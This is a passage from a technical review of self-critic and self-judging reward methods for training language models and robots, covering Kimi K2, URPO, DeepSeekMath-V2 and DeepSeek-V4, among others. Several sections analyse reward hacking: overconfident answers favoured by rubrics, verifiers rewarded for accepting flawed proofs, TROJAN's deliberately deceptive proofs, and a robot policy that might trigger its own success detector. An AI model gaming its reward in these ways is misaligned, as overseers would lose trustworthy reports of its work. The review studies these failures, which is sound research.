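where $\bar r$ is the average reward of the answers and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the previous policy. An answer's term is zero once its log-probability has changed by $(r - \bar r)/\tau$. A larger $\tau$ therefore means a smaller change, much like $\beta$ in the standard objective. But the comparison is with the previous policy, not a fixed one, so $\tau$ limits each update and not the total distance the model travels. Two other measures also restrain training. The model keeps learning from hand-picked examples so that it doesn't forget them, and answers that exceed a token budget for their type of task incur a penalty. The budget should also limit any bias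 of the critic towards long answers.

### One request through the pipeline

Suppose a user asks whether to take a job in another city or stay near their parents, and the actor writes four answers:

- A recommends the job, gives two reasons and suggests regular visits home.
- B explains that the choice depends on the parents' health, which the user hasn't mentioned, and asks about it.
- C calls this a wonderful question and then gives much the same advice as A.
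- D lists 14 considerations and adds that the list covers everything the user needs.

The four answers form six pairs to compare. C breaks the rule against opening praise, and D breaks the one against justifying itself. D also contains a long list, which the clarity rubric discourages. A beats B because the same rubric calls for a single, well-defined answer when the user expects a choice.

The Kimi Team give no formula for turning the ranking into a reward. If the reward is the share of comparisons won and $\tau = 0.5$, the loss pushes the probabilities towards these changes:

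| Answer | Comparisons won | Reward | Reward minus average | Probability multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1.00 | +0.50 | 2.7 |
| B | 2 | 0.67 | +0.17 | 1.4 |
| C | 1 | 0.33 | −0.17 | 0.7 |
| D | 0 | 0.00 | −0.50 | 0.4 |

Meanwhile, the actor attempts a mathematics problem with a known answer. The critic might compare a right solution with a wrong one, and training could correct the critic if it prefers the wrong one. This can teach the critic to check a calculation or notice a skipped condition, but the known answer provides no evidence about whether A or B is better advice.

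B may well be the better answer, and the Kimi Team acknowledge the problem. They warn that the rubrics may favour confident-sounding answers even to ambiguous questions, because the prescriptive rules penalise disclaimers and hedges such as "I might be wrong" and the clarity rubric rewards decisive answers. Neither of the two published prescriptive rules mentions hedging, so the penalty must come from how the critic applies them or from other rules. The model may therefore overstate its certainty. The Kimi Team don't estimate how often this happens, but suggest that later rubrics could treat uncertainty more carefully.

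Checkable tasks won't necessarily correct this. A program that compares only final answers gives the same reward to a hesitant wrong answer and a confident wrong answer, so the model earns nothing extra for expressing doubt.

### What the Kimi Team measured

The finished model did well on open-ended tasks. On Arena-Hard v2.0, where a language model judges the answers, Kimi K2 had a win rate of 85.0% in creative writing. The best of the six other models tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 72.8%. On hard prompts, Kimi K2's win rate was 54.5%, below Claude Opus 4's 59.7%. On Moonshot's own Chinese-language benchmark, Kimi K2 won 65.4% of comparisons with ChatGPT-4o and lost 17.0%.

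A language-model judge might share the critic's bias toward confident prose, so human votes are better evidence. On 17 July 2025, Kimi K2 ranked fifth on the LMSYS Arena leaderboard and first among open models, based on more than 3,000 blind votes.

None of this shows how much the self-critic contributed. The Kimi Team ran ablations on the optimiser, the architecture and the rephrasing of pretraining text, but reported no run that removed the self-critic, froze it or replaced it with a separate reward model. They also didn't report the critic's accuracy before and after its updates. The claim that checkable tasks improve subjective judgement is therefore a reason for the design that no reported result supports. The best evidence on this claim comes from smaller experiments.

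### One model against a separate reward model

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *URPO*, compared a model that judges itself with one that learns from a separate reward model. Their method trains one model in two roles, which they call player and referee, with GRPO and three kinds of data:

- On mathematics and code, a rule checks the model's answer.
- On preference data, the model scores several given answers. Its reward is Kendall's tau, the rank correlation that CREAM uses, between its ranking and the known one.
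- On open-ended requests, the model writes eight answers and then scores them all under one prompt. Those scores are the rewards.

Training leaves out the open-ended requests for the first 100 steps so that the model can learn to judge before its scores count as rewards. The training uses no KL penalty.

The strongest baseline used a separate generative reward model trained on preference data for the same scoring task. In the table, instruction following is the AlpacaEval score with GPT-4o as judge, and mathematics is an average over school and competition problems.

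| Starting model | Instructions, separate judge | Instructions, URPO | Mathematics, separate judge | Mathematics, URPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B base | 42.24 | 44.84 | 32.66 | 35.66 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 39.38 | 42.36 | 31.64 | 31.83 |
| Qwen3-8B base | 36.77 | 39.25 | 39.75 | 39.57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B with extra reasoning training | 36.15 | 41.49 | 26.42 | 27.43 |

URPO was better at following instructions in all four cases, by 2.5 to 5.3 points. Its lead in mathematics was substantial only for the Qwen2.5 base model. The ordinary Llama-3.1-8B's performance collapsed during training, so Lu, Wang and colleagues switched to a version with extra training on reasoning data. They conclude that a base model needs some competence before this kind of training can work.

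These results favour URPO as a whole, but they don't isolate the effect of self-judging. URPO's policy also learned from the preference data, whereas in the baseline only the reward model did. A version of URPO trained without open-ended requests, and so without self-reward, averaged 35.03 in mathematics, almost as high as the full method's average. The gain in mathematics therefore probably came from something other than self-reward, perhaps practice at judging.

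Self-judged requests mattered much more for instruction following. Without them, training on checkable tasks and preference data made the model worse at open-ended requests. Its AlpacaEval score was 31.43, about 13 points below the full method and 10 below the untrained model. The separate reward model also avoided this loss, so using the model's own judgement instead gained only a few points.

### Does skill at checkable tasks carry over?

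URPO also provides a test of the Kimi Team's claim, because Lu, Wang and colleagues varied the training data and measured judging with RewardBench, which asks a judge to identify the better answer. These are the accuracies for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Training data | Chat (%) | Hard chat (%) | Safety (%) | Reasoning (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.64 | 46.60 | 65.81 | 50.84 | 57.22 |
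| Checkable problems and self-judged requests | 76.40 | 48.90 | 61.35 | 62.91 | 62.39 |
| Preferences only (separate reward model) | 96.65 | 63.82 | 86.89 | 86.84 | 83.55 |
| Preferences and self-judged requests | 93.16 | 71.71 | 88.65 | 85.30 | 84.70 |
| Preferences and checkable problems | 94.69 | 73.68 | 87.36 | 84.88 | 85.15 |

Without preference data, the model became 12 points better at judging reasoning and 11 points better on ordinary chat, but only about 2 points better on hard chat, and it got worse on safety. Some skill carried over, but not enough to produce a good general judge. This is consistent with Kimi K2's use of preference data to prepare its critic. The result doesn't show whether Kimi K2's critic updates work, because this model learned to solve checkable problems, whereas Kimi K2's developers also use such problems to update the critic.

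Lu, Wang and colleagues credit the checkable problems for the last row's lead over the separate reward model. The evidence for this is weak, since training on preferences and self-judged requests achieved most of that gain. Adding checkable problems also coincided with slightly worse judgement of reasoning, where they should have helped most. Nearly all of the improvement was on hard chat.

The judge that scored 85.15% had not trained on its own open-ended answers, so self-rewarding can't explain its score. The 44.84 on AlpacaEval came from a different model, although the abstract of *URPO* presents the two scores together.

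Experiments with images suggest that training a model to answer questions can make it a worse judge. In *LLaVA-Critic-R1*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images and text, on visual problems with known answers. Its answers improved, but its average score on two judging benchmarks fell from 61.3 to 57.2. Three other models trained to answer visual questions scored between 32.3 and 59.8. When the researchers trained a model first to judge and then to answer, its judging score fell from 68.1 to 62.9. A model that keeps learning to answer may therefore need continued training as a judge, which is a reason to update the critic throughout training, as Kimi K2's developers did.

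### Learning to answer by judging

The main finding of Wang, Li and colleagues concerns the opposite direction, from judging to answering. They collected about 40,000 examples, each with an image, a question, two answers from other models and a label for the better one. The labels came from people or GPT models. The researchers removed GPT's written explanations so that the model had to work out its own reasons. With $r_{\text{pref}}$ equal to 1 for a correct verdict and $r_{\text{format}}$ equal to 1 for reasoning in the required format before the verdict, the reward was

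$$r = 0.9\,r_{\text{pref}} + 0.1\,r_{\text{format}}$$

This training never rewarded the model for answering a question about an image, yet its answers improved. The table shows averages for several groups of benchmarks:

| Training of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Perception | Image reasoning | Video reasoning | Judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, answers directly | 58.6 | 42.1 | 46.3 | 61.3 |
| None, prompted to reason first | 57.4 | 43.2 | 49.3 | 62.0 |
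| Format reward only | 57.4 | 43.9 | 49.5 | 62.6 |
| Judging | 60.7 | 45.8 | 53.2 | 68.1 |
| Answering | 60.2 | 46.9 | 51.5 | 57.2 |
| Answering, then judging | 61.4 | 47.7 | 52.7 | 64.9 |

The format-only control run accounts for about half of the improvement in image and video reasoning, so part of the benefit came from learning to reason before answering. It didn't help perception, where judging added 2.1 points to the untrained model's score. Wang, Li and colleagues suggest that deciding which answer matches a picture trains a model to look more carefully. People and GPT models also supplied information about the images through the labels, so the model didn't improve by its own judgement alone.

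Judging practice also improved best-of-n selection. The trained model wrote 128 answers per question and chose one through a knockout tournament of pairwise comparisons. This raised its average accuracy on five benchmarks from 54.9% with one answer to 64.0%. A majority vote reached 58.3%, and the original Qwen model reached 59.4% when it judged the same answers. Choosing a correct answer whenever there was one would have given 93.9%. Some of those correct answers were probably lucky guesses, but the model still failed to choose a correct answer on many questions where it had written one.

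These experiments support training one model both to answer and to judge, but the verdicts that improved answering had known labels. The experiments don't show that a model can improve by rewarding itself on questions where nobody knows the better answer.

### DeepSeek-V4's generative reward model

DeepSeek used the same network as policy and judge in a larger system. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes a series of models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters. Rules and test cases supply the reward on tasks that are easy to verify. For hard-to-verify tasks, the developers prepared training data with rubrics and replaced conventional reward models with a generative reward model that evaluates the policy's outputs.

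The policy itself serves as this reward model, and reinforcement learning jointly improves its judging and answering. According to DeepSeek-AI, this lets the model use its reasoning ability when it evaluates answers and makes the scores highly robust. DeepSeek-AI also claims better performance with only a small, varied set of human annotations. Its description of the method doesn't include the judge's accuracy, the number of annotations or a comparison with a conventional reward model, so it is evidence that a major developer adopted the approach but not that the approach caused any particular gain.

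DeepSeek uses this reward when training separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics, coding and instruction following. A single model then learns from the token probabilities that more than ten of these specialists assign to its outputs. This distillation replaces the mixed reinforcement learning that DeepSeek used for its previous model.

### A small penalty for an agent's own mistakes

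Even when a program can check whether an agent completed a task, the result doesn't show which steps helped. Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *StraTA*, use self-judgement only for this part of the reward. Their agent writes a short strategy at the start of a task and keeps it in its prompt. After each attempt, the same model rereads the whole record and flags steps that neither followed the strategy nor helped the task succeed. Apart from penalties for length and format, the reward for step $t$ is

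$$R_t = R_{\text{outcome}} - 0.1 \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{step } t \text{ flagged}]$$

The agent gets no reward for the flags themselves, so training doesn't directly teach it to be lenient or harsh. If a successful attempt earns 1 and a failed one 0, a flagged step in a successful attempt still gets 0.9, far more than any step in a failed one.

The small weight limits the influence of self-judgement less when all attempts have the same outcome. Xue and colleagues apply GRPO's normalisation to the steps of eight attempts under one strategy. Suppose the agent flags a tenth of the steps. If half the steps come from successful attempts and half from failures, a flagged step in a success has an advantage of about +0.8 and an unflagged one about +1.0. If all eight attempts succeed, only the flags distinguish the steps, and dividing by the small standard deviation magnifies the difference. Flagged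 steps have an advantage of −3 and the others +0.33, and changing the weight from 0.1 to 0.01 would not alter these values. Self-judgement is therefore a minor correction on tasks the agent sometimes fails, but it can determine the whole update on tasks it has mastered.

An ablation with Qwen2.5-3B measures the effect on task success, but not how often the flags were right. The other component in the table makes the agent try more varied strategies. Each figure is an average over three random seeds.

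| Version | ALFWorld success (%) | WebShop success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Strategies only | 79.0 | 64.0 |
| With self-judgement | 81.9 | 66.7 |
| With varied strategies | 87.9 | 64.6 |
| With both | 88.6 | 73.4 |

Self-judgement added 2.7 points on WebShop when used alone and 8.8 when combined with varied strategies. On ALFWorld it added 2.9 and 0.7 points respectively, both within the variation between seeds. Judging adds little computation because the agent does it once per attempt instead of once per step. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the full method completed 93.1% of ALFWorld tasks and 84.2% of WebShop tasks, compared with 79.3% and 71.5% for GRPO, but those gains also include the benefit of writing and varying strategies.

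## DeepSeekMath-V2: a proof writer trained to check proofs

Moonshot AI mixed tasks that a program can check with tasks that only a model can judge. Proofs in ordinary language fall between the two, because a proof is either right or wrong, but no ordinary program can check which. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to check proofs, used it to reward a model that writes them, and taught the writer to grade its own proofs in the same way.

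### Why a right answer isn't enough

Suppose a model has to find all positive whole numbers $n$ for which $2^n + 1$ is divisible by 3. It can try 1 to 6, find that 1, 3 and 5 work, and answer "all odd $n$". The answer is right, so a verifiable reward that compares final answers would give it the full score, although the model hasn't proved it. If the task is to prove a given statement, there is no final answer to compare.

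Shao and colleagues found that models trained on final answers were also poor judges of proofs and often accepted ones with obvious logical errors. Without a generation-verification gap, such a model can't pick out its better proofs. Many errors are also hard to see. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) points out that one false claim in the middle of a proof can invalidate the whole argument even when every other step is locally valid.

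### A verifier, and a check on the faults it reports

The verifier reads a problem and a proof, lists any faults and gives a score. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a sound one with minor errors or missing details gets 0.5, and one with a fatal error or gap gets 0. For training data, Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 problems from Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics. An existing DeepSeek model wrote proofs and revised them over several rounds, and mathematical experts scored a random sample. The paper doesn't give the size of that sample. The verifier then learned by GRPO to match the experts, with the reward

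$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

where $s'$ is the verifier's score and $s$ the expert's. A format reward, $R_{\text{format}}$, is 1 if the response contains both an evaluation and a score in the required form, and 0 otherwise.

This reward depends only on the score. Suppose the fifth step of a proof divides by a quantity that may be zero. A verifier that gives the proof 0 but places the error in the second step, which is sound, still gets full reward. A writer that used this feedback would repair the wrong step.

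Shao and colleagues therefore had experts grade the verifier's analyses too, and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, on those grades. It rates an analysis 0 if none of the reported faults is real and 0.5 if only some are. If all of them are real, the rating is 1, or 0.5 if the analysis is badly worded or its score doesn't fit the faults. The verifier's reward became

$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

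so the verifier that blamed the second step now earns nothing. The average rating of its analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier supplied those ratings, however, and the verifier had just trained on them.

The meta-verifier checks only for false alarms. Its instructions are to accept an analysis that reports no faults, even if the proof has obvious errors, so only $R_{\text{score}}$ penalises the verifier for accepting a flawed proof. Multiplying the rewards can even favour doing so. If a proof deserves 0.5 and the verifier can't locate the minor error, calling the proof perfect earns 0.5, while giving the right score with an invented fault earns 0. The unchanged accuracy of the scores suggests that this did little harm on average.

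### Rewarding an accurate self-assessment

Rewarding the writer for good proofs didn't make it a good judge of them. When Shao and colleagues asked it to write and assess a proof in one response, it tended to call the proof correct even where the verifier easily found errors. They therefore made the assessment part of the reward. The writer produces a proof $Y$ and then an assessment $Z$ in the verifier's format, and earns

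$$R = R_{\text{format}} \cdot (0.76\,R_Y + 0.24\,R_Z), \qquad R_Z = R_{\text{score}}(s', s) \cdot R_{\text{meta}}(Z)$$

$R_Y$ is the verifier's score $s$ for the proof, $s'$ is the score the writer gives its own proof, and $R_{\text{meta}}(Z)$ rates the faults the writer reports.

Take a proof with a fatal error, which the verifier scores 0. If the writer also gives it 0 and names the real error, $R_Z$ is 1 and the total is 0.24. If the writer praises the proof and gives it 1, $R_{\text{score}}$ is 0 and so is the total. The same calculation for other cases, assuming that any fault the writer reports is real, gives:

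| Proof | Verifier's score | Writer's own score | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal error, honestly assessed | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Fatal error, praised | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Minor error, honestly assessed | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Minor error, praised | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Complete, recognised as complete | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

The proof writer gets less than half as much reward for correctly rating a proof as failed as for overrating one that is nearly complete. It therefore can't get a high reward just by rating bad proofs accurately. Its reward is highest when it finds and fixes the faults before giving its final response.

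The formula relies on the verifier's score, so when that score is wrong, it can penalize the writer for judging its own proof correctly. If the verifier misses a fatal error and gives the proof 1, a writer that also gives it 1 earns the full reward, while a writer that spots the error and gives it 0 earns only 0.76. The formula also doesn't reward the writer for expressing doubt. If the verifier is 60% likely to give 1 and 40% likely to give 0, the writer's expected $R_{\text{score}}$ is 0.6 if it claims 1 but only 0.5 if it claims 0.5.

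### Verifier and writer in turn

Each round of training improves the verifier first. The writer then starts as a copy of the verifier and learns from the verifier's rewards. From the second round on, the verifier starts from a checkpoint that combines proof checking and proof writing, which Shao and colleagues made by fine-tuning on selected outputs from the previous round.

During training, the writer and the verifier that rewards it are separate copies that started from the same model. The first meta-verifier was a separate model, but the improved verifier also trained on the experts' grades for analyses, so it can grade both the writer's proof and the assessment the writer generates of that proof. In the largest searches at inference time, the final writer does all the writing and checking. This makes it a self-critic in the strict sense, although it learned to judge from experts' grades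 and from another copy's rewards.

As the writer improves, its errors become subtler, and the verifier needs freshly labelled proofs to keep up. At first, experts labelled them with the verifier's analyses as a guide. Shao and colleagues then automated the work:

1. The verifier analyses each new proof $n$ times.
2. For every analysis that reports a fault, the program collects $m$ meta-verifications, and a majority decides whether the analysis stands.
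3. If at least $k$ of the analyses with the lowest score stand, the proof gets that score. If no reported fault proves real, it gets 1. Any other proof goes to the experts or out of the data.

If one analysis has a 20% chance of finding a subtle error, 16 independent analyses have a 97% chance of finding it at least once. Running many analyses can therefore produce better labels than the verifier's single analysis, and the next verifier can learn from those labels to find such errors in fewer attempts. This procedure replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with expert judgement in quality checks, but they give no figure.

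The calculation is wrong for any kind of error that the verifier never recognises, as with the imperfect judge in tree search. All 16 analyses then pass a proof with that error, the procedure labels it 1, and the next verifier is trained to accept such proofs.

### Competition results

| Test | Result | Who graded the proofs |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) 2025 | 5 of 6 problems, 83.3% of points | mathematical experts |
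| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 problems and part of another, 73.8% of points | mathematical experts |
| Putnam 2024, for North American undergraduates | 118 of 120 points | mathematical experts |
| IMO-ProofBench, 30 basic problems | 99.0% | DeepSeek's experts |
| IMO-ProofBench, 30 advanced problems | 61.9% | DeepSeek's experts |
| 91 in-house problems, one attempt without revision | ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five subjects | DeepSeekMath-V2's own verifier |

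The two olympiad scores are at gold-medal level, and the best human score on that Putnam was 90. The IMO-ProofBench percentages appear in a chart reproduced in The Decoder's *DeepseekMath-V2 is Deepseek's latest attempt to pop the US AI bubble*. On the basic problems, the model outscored Google's Gemini Deep Think, which got 89.0% in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark.

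The last row is the weakest evidence, because the writer was trained to score well with earlier versions of the verifier that graded it, and the competing models weren't. Expert grading is much stronger evidence, but Shao and colleagues arranged it themselves and report no official marks from the contests. All three contests also took place before the model's release in November 2025, so some of their problems may have been in its training data.

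The contest results required a large search. For each problem, the model wrote 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times, writing an analysis each time. It then took the 64 proofs with the best average scores, paired each with eight of its analyses, preferably ones that reported faults, and wrote a revision for every pair. This produced 512 new proofs per round, for up to 16 rounds. The search stopped early if a proof passed all 64 checks. According to Shao and colleagues, the final proofs for the fully solved problems passed every check, and for the other problems the model usually identified the real faults in its proofs.

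A smaller experiment measured repeated self-verification more directly, using 31 problems from the 2024 IMO shortlist. In each of 32 separate attempts per problem, the writer revised its proof until it gave itself full marks or had written eight versions. Average scores rose substantially as the limit on versions increased, and the proof that the writer rated highest scored much higher than the average one. The model's own final verifier also graded this experiment, so the results are better evidence that the writer and the verifier agree than that either is right.

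### The same loop without training

A few months earlier, Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, had got the same number of IMO problems from existing models by prompting alone. In their pipeline, one model plays every part:

1. It writes a solution, under instructions that value rigour over a correct final answer.
2. It reviews and improves the solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro usually spent its whole allowance of 32,768 reasoning tokens on the first draft, so this step gives it a second allowance.
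3. Under a verifier prompt, it checks every step and writes a report that separates critical errors from gaps in justification.
4. It can review the report and delete complaints that aren't real, much as DeepSeek's meta-verifier does.
5. It revises the solution and returns to step 3.

The pipeline accepts a solution only if it passes five checks, and stops if serious faults keep appearing. It solved Problems 1 to 5 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5. Huang and Yang report this as 85.7%, though five of six is 83.3%. MathArena, a project that tests models on new competitions, had measured much lower scores when each model picked the best of its own 32 solutions: GPT-5 got 38.1%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 31.6% and Grok-4 21.4%.

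All three models failed on Problem 6, and repeated checking can't supply an idea that a model doesn't have. Gemini's attempt assumed that every tile in a grid must lie entirely in one of two regions, but a tile can extend across both.

The IMO comparison is uneven. Human graders marked MathArena's baseline, whereas Huang and Yang offer their published proofs as evidence and don't say how many times they ran the pipeline. In their first experiments they also gave Gemini hints, to use induction on Problem 1 and analytic geometry on Problem 2. They later solved both without hints, using more computation. The round-up *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* records an early complaint that Huang and Yang had added many steps without publishing the details. They have since answered it by releasing their code and prompts.

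Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) notes that the IMO usually has two hard problems but had only one in 2025, so a system could solve five of the six problems without solving a hard one. This also affects the evaluation of DeepSeekMath-V2.

Tests by others had mixed results. MathArena ran the pipeline with Gemini 2.5 Pro on a 2025 competition for university students, held after Huang and Yang had released their code. It scored 94.5%, against 57.7% for Gemini alone. On IMO-ProofBench, expert graders gave it 69.5% on the basic problems and 24.8% on the advanced ones, compared with 55.2% and 17.6% for Gemini alone. The gains are real but much smaller than the IMO figures suggest. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) reports a different method that more than doubled the pipeline's expert-graded score on the advanced problems with the same model and about a tenth of the budget,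 so the pipeline evidently used much of its computation inefficiently.

Huang and Yang observed that their verifier rarely missed critical errors and that a few more runs would very likely catch any it missed. They didn't measure its error rate.

### Wrong proofs that model graders accept

Work from 2026 gives several reasons to doubt that this observation holds generally. In *QEDBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of university-level proofs, some of the statements to be proved were false. Some models produced proofs anyway by inventing algebraic facts, and nearly every frontier judge gave these proofs 0.9 out of 1. In another problem, one direction of an "if and only if" statement was false, and judges marked down a model that found a counterexample because it had not proved the statement as given. So a judge can go wrong by accepting a false problem statement, even when it is able to follow the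 mathematics.

*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tested graders on 21 research-level proofs. Its baseline graders missed the flaws in the invalid proofs and reported nonexistent gaps in valid ones. A stricter agent, which checks single steps and must confirm each suspected flaw, caught the flaw in all 10 invalid proofs and passed 8 of the 11 valid ones. It rejected one valid proof because the stated conditions allowed a matrix to have zeros on its diagonal, which a specialist would have assumed was ruled out. The sample of invalid proofs is small, and an agent that missed a quarter of such flaws would still catch all 10 about 6% of the time.

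The choice of grader matters too. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) cites evidence that frontier models judge proofs well, but the team couldn't afford to use them at scale. They tried three cheaper models and rejected them as judges of correctness because each was either too inaccurate or clearly biased towards proofs from certain models.

Optimising a proof against a grader makes false acceptances more likely. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* used an automatic grader whose scores correlate at 0.93 with human ones but can be less accurate on proofs written by models. It treats any divergence between this grader and human experts as a possible sign of reward hacking within the prompt, where revision removes what the critic flags but leaves the real error. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses this effect on purpose. Its method, TROJAN, runs a self-critique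 loop to produce convincing but flawed proofs for testing graders. The search in DeepSeekMath-V2 is also a self-critique loop, though it aims for correct proofs, and passing 64 checks by the same model doesn't by itself show that a proof is correct rather than merely convincing.

These studies show that the rate of false acceptance depends heavily on who wrote the proof and why. Several of them chose or built proofs to be deceptive, so together they don't establish a general rate.

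### A formal checker has the last word

*Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a paper on using language models in economic theory, concludes that verification must come from "a source the prover cannot satisfy by agreement". It cites a benchmark of false theorems on which the best model tested "proved" about 29% of them. A model's own confidence doesn't guarantee correctness, but the paper goes too far when it calls that confidence uninformative, because DeepSeekMath-V2 usually recognised the faults in the contest proofs it failed to complete.

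Proof assistants such as Lean come much closer to one. The prover writes each step in a formal language, and a small core program, the kernel, accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules. DeepSeek combined this with self-verification in *DeepSeek-V4*, the model series whose policy also serves as its own reward model on hard-to-verify tasks. The pipeline has four stages:

1. The model writes candidate solutions in ordinary language.
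2. It checks them by the method of DeepSeekMath-V2 and discards those that fail.
3. An agent uses the remaining solutions as a guide while it writes a Lean proof of the formal version of the problem.
4. A strict verifier called Comparator accepts or rejects the Lean proof, and only accepted proofs count.

A mistake by the self-critic does much less harm here than in DeepSeekMath-V2, where the writer learns from every false acceptance. If the critic passes a flawed argument, the agent may waste time on it, but Comparator won't accept a Lean proof that repeats the flaw. If the critic discards a good argument, the agent loses a useful idea.

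This pipeline scored 120 out of 120 on Putnam 2025. That score is firmer than the 118 that experts awarded DeepSeekMath-V2 on the previous year's problems, because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the proofs. But it is weaker evidence for the value of self-criticism. DeepSeek-AI reports results for its simpler setup, an agent with the Lean compiler and a search tool, on a different set of Putnam problems, which leaves unclear how much the self-verified solutions contributed. Formal provers can also do well without this filter. Shao and colleagues note that Seed-Prover, ByteDance's formal system, likewise solved five of the six problems from IMO 2025.

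Lean checks a proof against the formal statement it receives, so someone still has to confirm that this statement matches the original problem. Huang and Yang give another reason to keep working in ordinary language: most mathematicians can't easily read formal proofs. An informal proof that guided the agent may be easier to follow, but Comparator doesn't check it, and it may contain a gap that the agent closed only in the Lean version.

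## Robots that score their own progress

Lean can check every step of a formal proof, but no comparable program can certify from a robot's camera images that a task is done. Engineers usually write a separate reward for each task and may have to install sensors to measure it, which becomes impractical as robots take on more tasks. In *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models* (2025), Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead had the model that controls the robot estimate its own progress.

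### Counting the steps that remain

The researchers started with PaLI, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters that takes images and text as input and outputs text. They encoded robot movements as tokens so that PaLI could control a robot, then fine-tuned it on recorded demonstrations. From each moment in a recording, the model learns to predict the next action and how many time steps remain until the goal. The second prediction needs no extra labels, because the recording shows when the goal was reached.

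Let $d(o,g)$ be the average number of remaining steps that the model predicts when the cameras show $o$ and the goal is $g$. The reward for an action is the fall in this number, and a low enough value counts as success:

$$r_t = d(o_t, g) - d(o_{t+1}, g), \qquad \text{success if } d(o,g) \le s$$

where $s$ is a very small number of steps. Training then reinforces each action in proportion to its return, which adds up the rewards from that step onwards and multiplies each later one by a further factor of $\gamma = 0.9$.

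Suppose a robot arm pushes a block towards a target, the block slips sideways, and the arm corrects it:

| Step | Predicted steps left, before and after | Reward | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 6 → 4 | +2 | 2 + 0.9 × 1.7 = 3.53 |
| Slip | 4 → 5 | −1 | −1 + 0.9 × 3 = 1.7 |
| Correction | 5 → 2 | +3 | 3 |

If $s = 2$, the attempt ends here as a success. The slip gets about half as much reinforcement as the other two actions. Before discounting, the rewards add up to 4, which equals the total fall in $d$, so a robot can't accumulate reward by pushing a block back and forth.

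While the policy practises, a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model computes the rewards and detects success. This copy is an earlier snapshot of the policy, so it is a self-critic in the looser sense. It runs on its own processors, so the method still needs compute for a second network. Ghasemipour and colleagues found the threshold on $d$ much more reliable than training the model to answer directly whether the task was done.

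The prediction is also a value function, the older meaning of "critic" in reinforcement learning. If every step before the goal costs 1, the demonstrators' expected future reward is $V = -d$, and the reward splits into two parts:

$$r_t = (1-\gamma)\,V(o_{t+1}) + \big[\gamma V(o_{t+1}) - V(o_t)\big]$$

For the first push, the two parts are −0.4 and +2.4. The bracketed part speeds up learning without changing which policy is best. The other part favours situations from which the demonstrators would finish quickly, so it regularises training without a KL penalty. The policy can still outperform the demonstrators. In a toy navigation task, the demonstrations passed through five unnecessary waypoints before heading for the goal, but the policy learned a nearly optimal route after practising.

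### Practice compared with more demonstrations

Most of the experiments used LanguageTable, in which a robot arm pushes coloured blocks around a table to follow instructions such as "move the blue moon to the red pentagon". The full simulated dataset contains about 181,000 human demonstrations. The researchers trained on different fractions of this dataset and of a similar real-world one.

| Task | Success before practice | Success after | Practice |
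|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated blocks, a tenth of the demonstrations | 45% | 75% | 10% more robot time |
| Real blocks, 20% or 80% of the demonstrations | 62–63% | 87–88% | about 20 hours on 3 or 4 robots |
| Simulated blocks, demonstrations from real robots | 22% | 59% | episodes equal to 3% of the full dataset |
| Real banana, no banana demonstrations | 63% | 85% | about 8 hours on 2 robots |

Practice was far more efficient than collecting demonstrations. In simulation, imitating eight times as many demonstrations raised success only from 45% to 60%. On the real table, quadrupling the demonstrations made almost no difference to imitation. One person could supervise all the robots, mainly by resetting a table when a block fell off or when the blocks had not been shuffled for several minutes. In a simulated task for two arms, 5,000 demonstrations and 2,500 practice episodes gave better results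 than 10,000 demonstrations alone.

The simulated results are stronger evidence because a simulator tracks where the blocks are. On the real robots, the operators gave the model no success labels, and Ghasemipour and colleagues describe no separate human scoring of the results. If the model's detector produced the reported success rates, some of the gain could come from the policy learning to trigger the detector without completing the task.

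The researchers used a banana to test whether the policy could learn behaviour absent from the demonstrations. A banana spins when the arm pushes it in the wrong place, which the policy had not learned to handle from working with blocks. During practice, it learned to push at the middle or the tips, and the researchers' videos show the improvement. This is bootstrapping, since neither the policy nor its judge had trained on the task. But the policy had already practised with blocks and moved the banana successfully 63% of the time at the start, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method could teach a skill that the policy almost never performs by chance.

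Success rates fell again when the policy practised for too long. Ghasemipour and colleagues suspect that it over-optimises the reward, and they call for better stopping rules or adaptive regularisation. Their judge was frozen, so the decline can't have come from the judge getting worse during practice.

### What web-scale pretraining contributes

PaLI had learned from images and text together before training on any robot data. To measure how much this joint pretraining helped the reward model, the researchers replaced only that model and started every policy from the same kind of PaLI checkpoint. One replacement used the same architecture with random initial weights. The other combined a vision model and a language model that had been pretrained separately. Both then learned to predict remaining steps from the same demonstrations.

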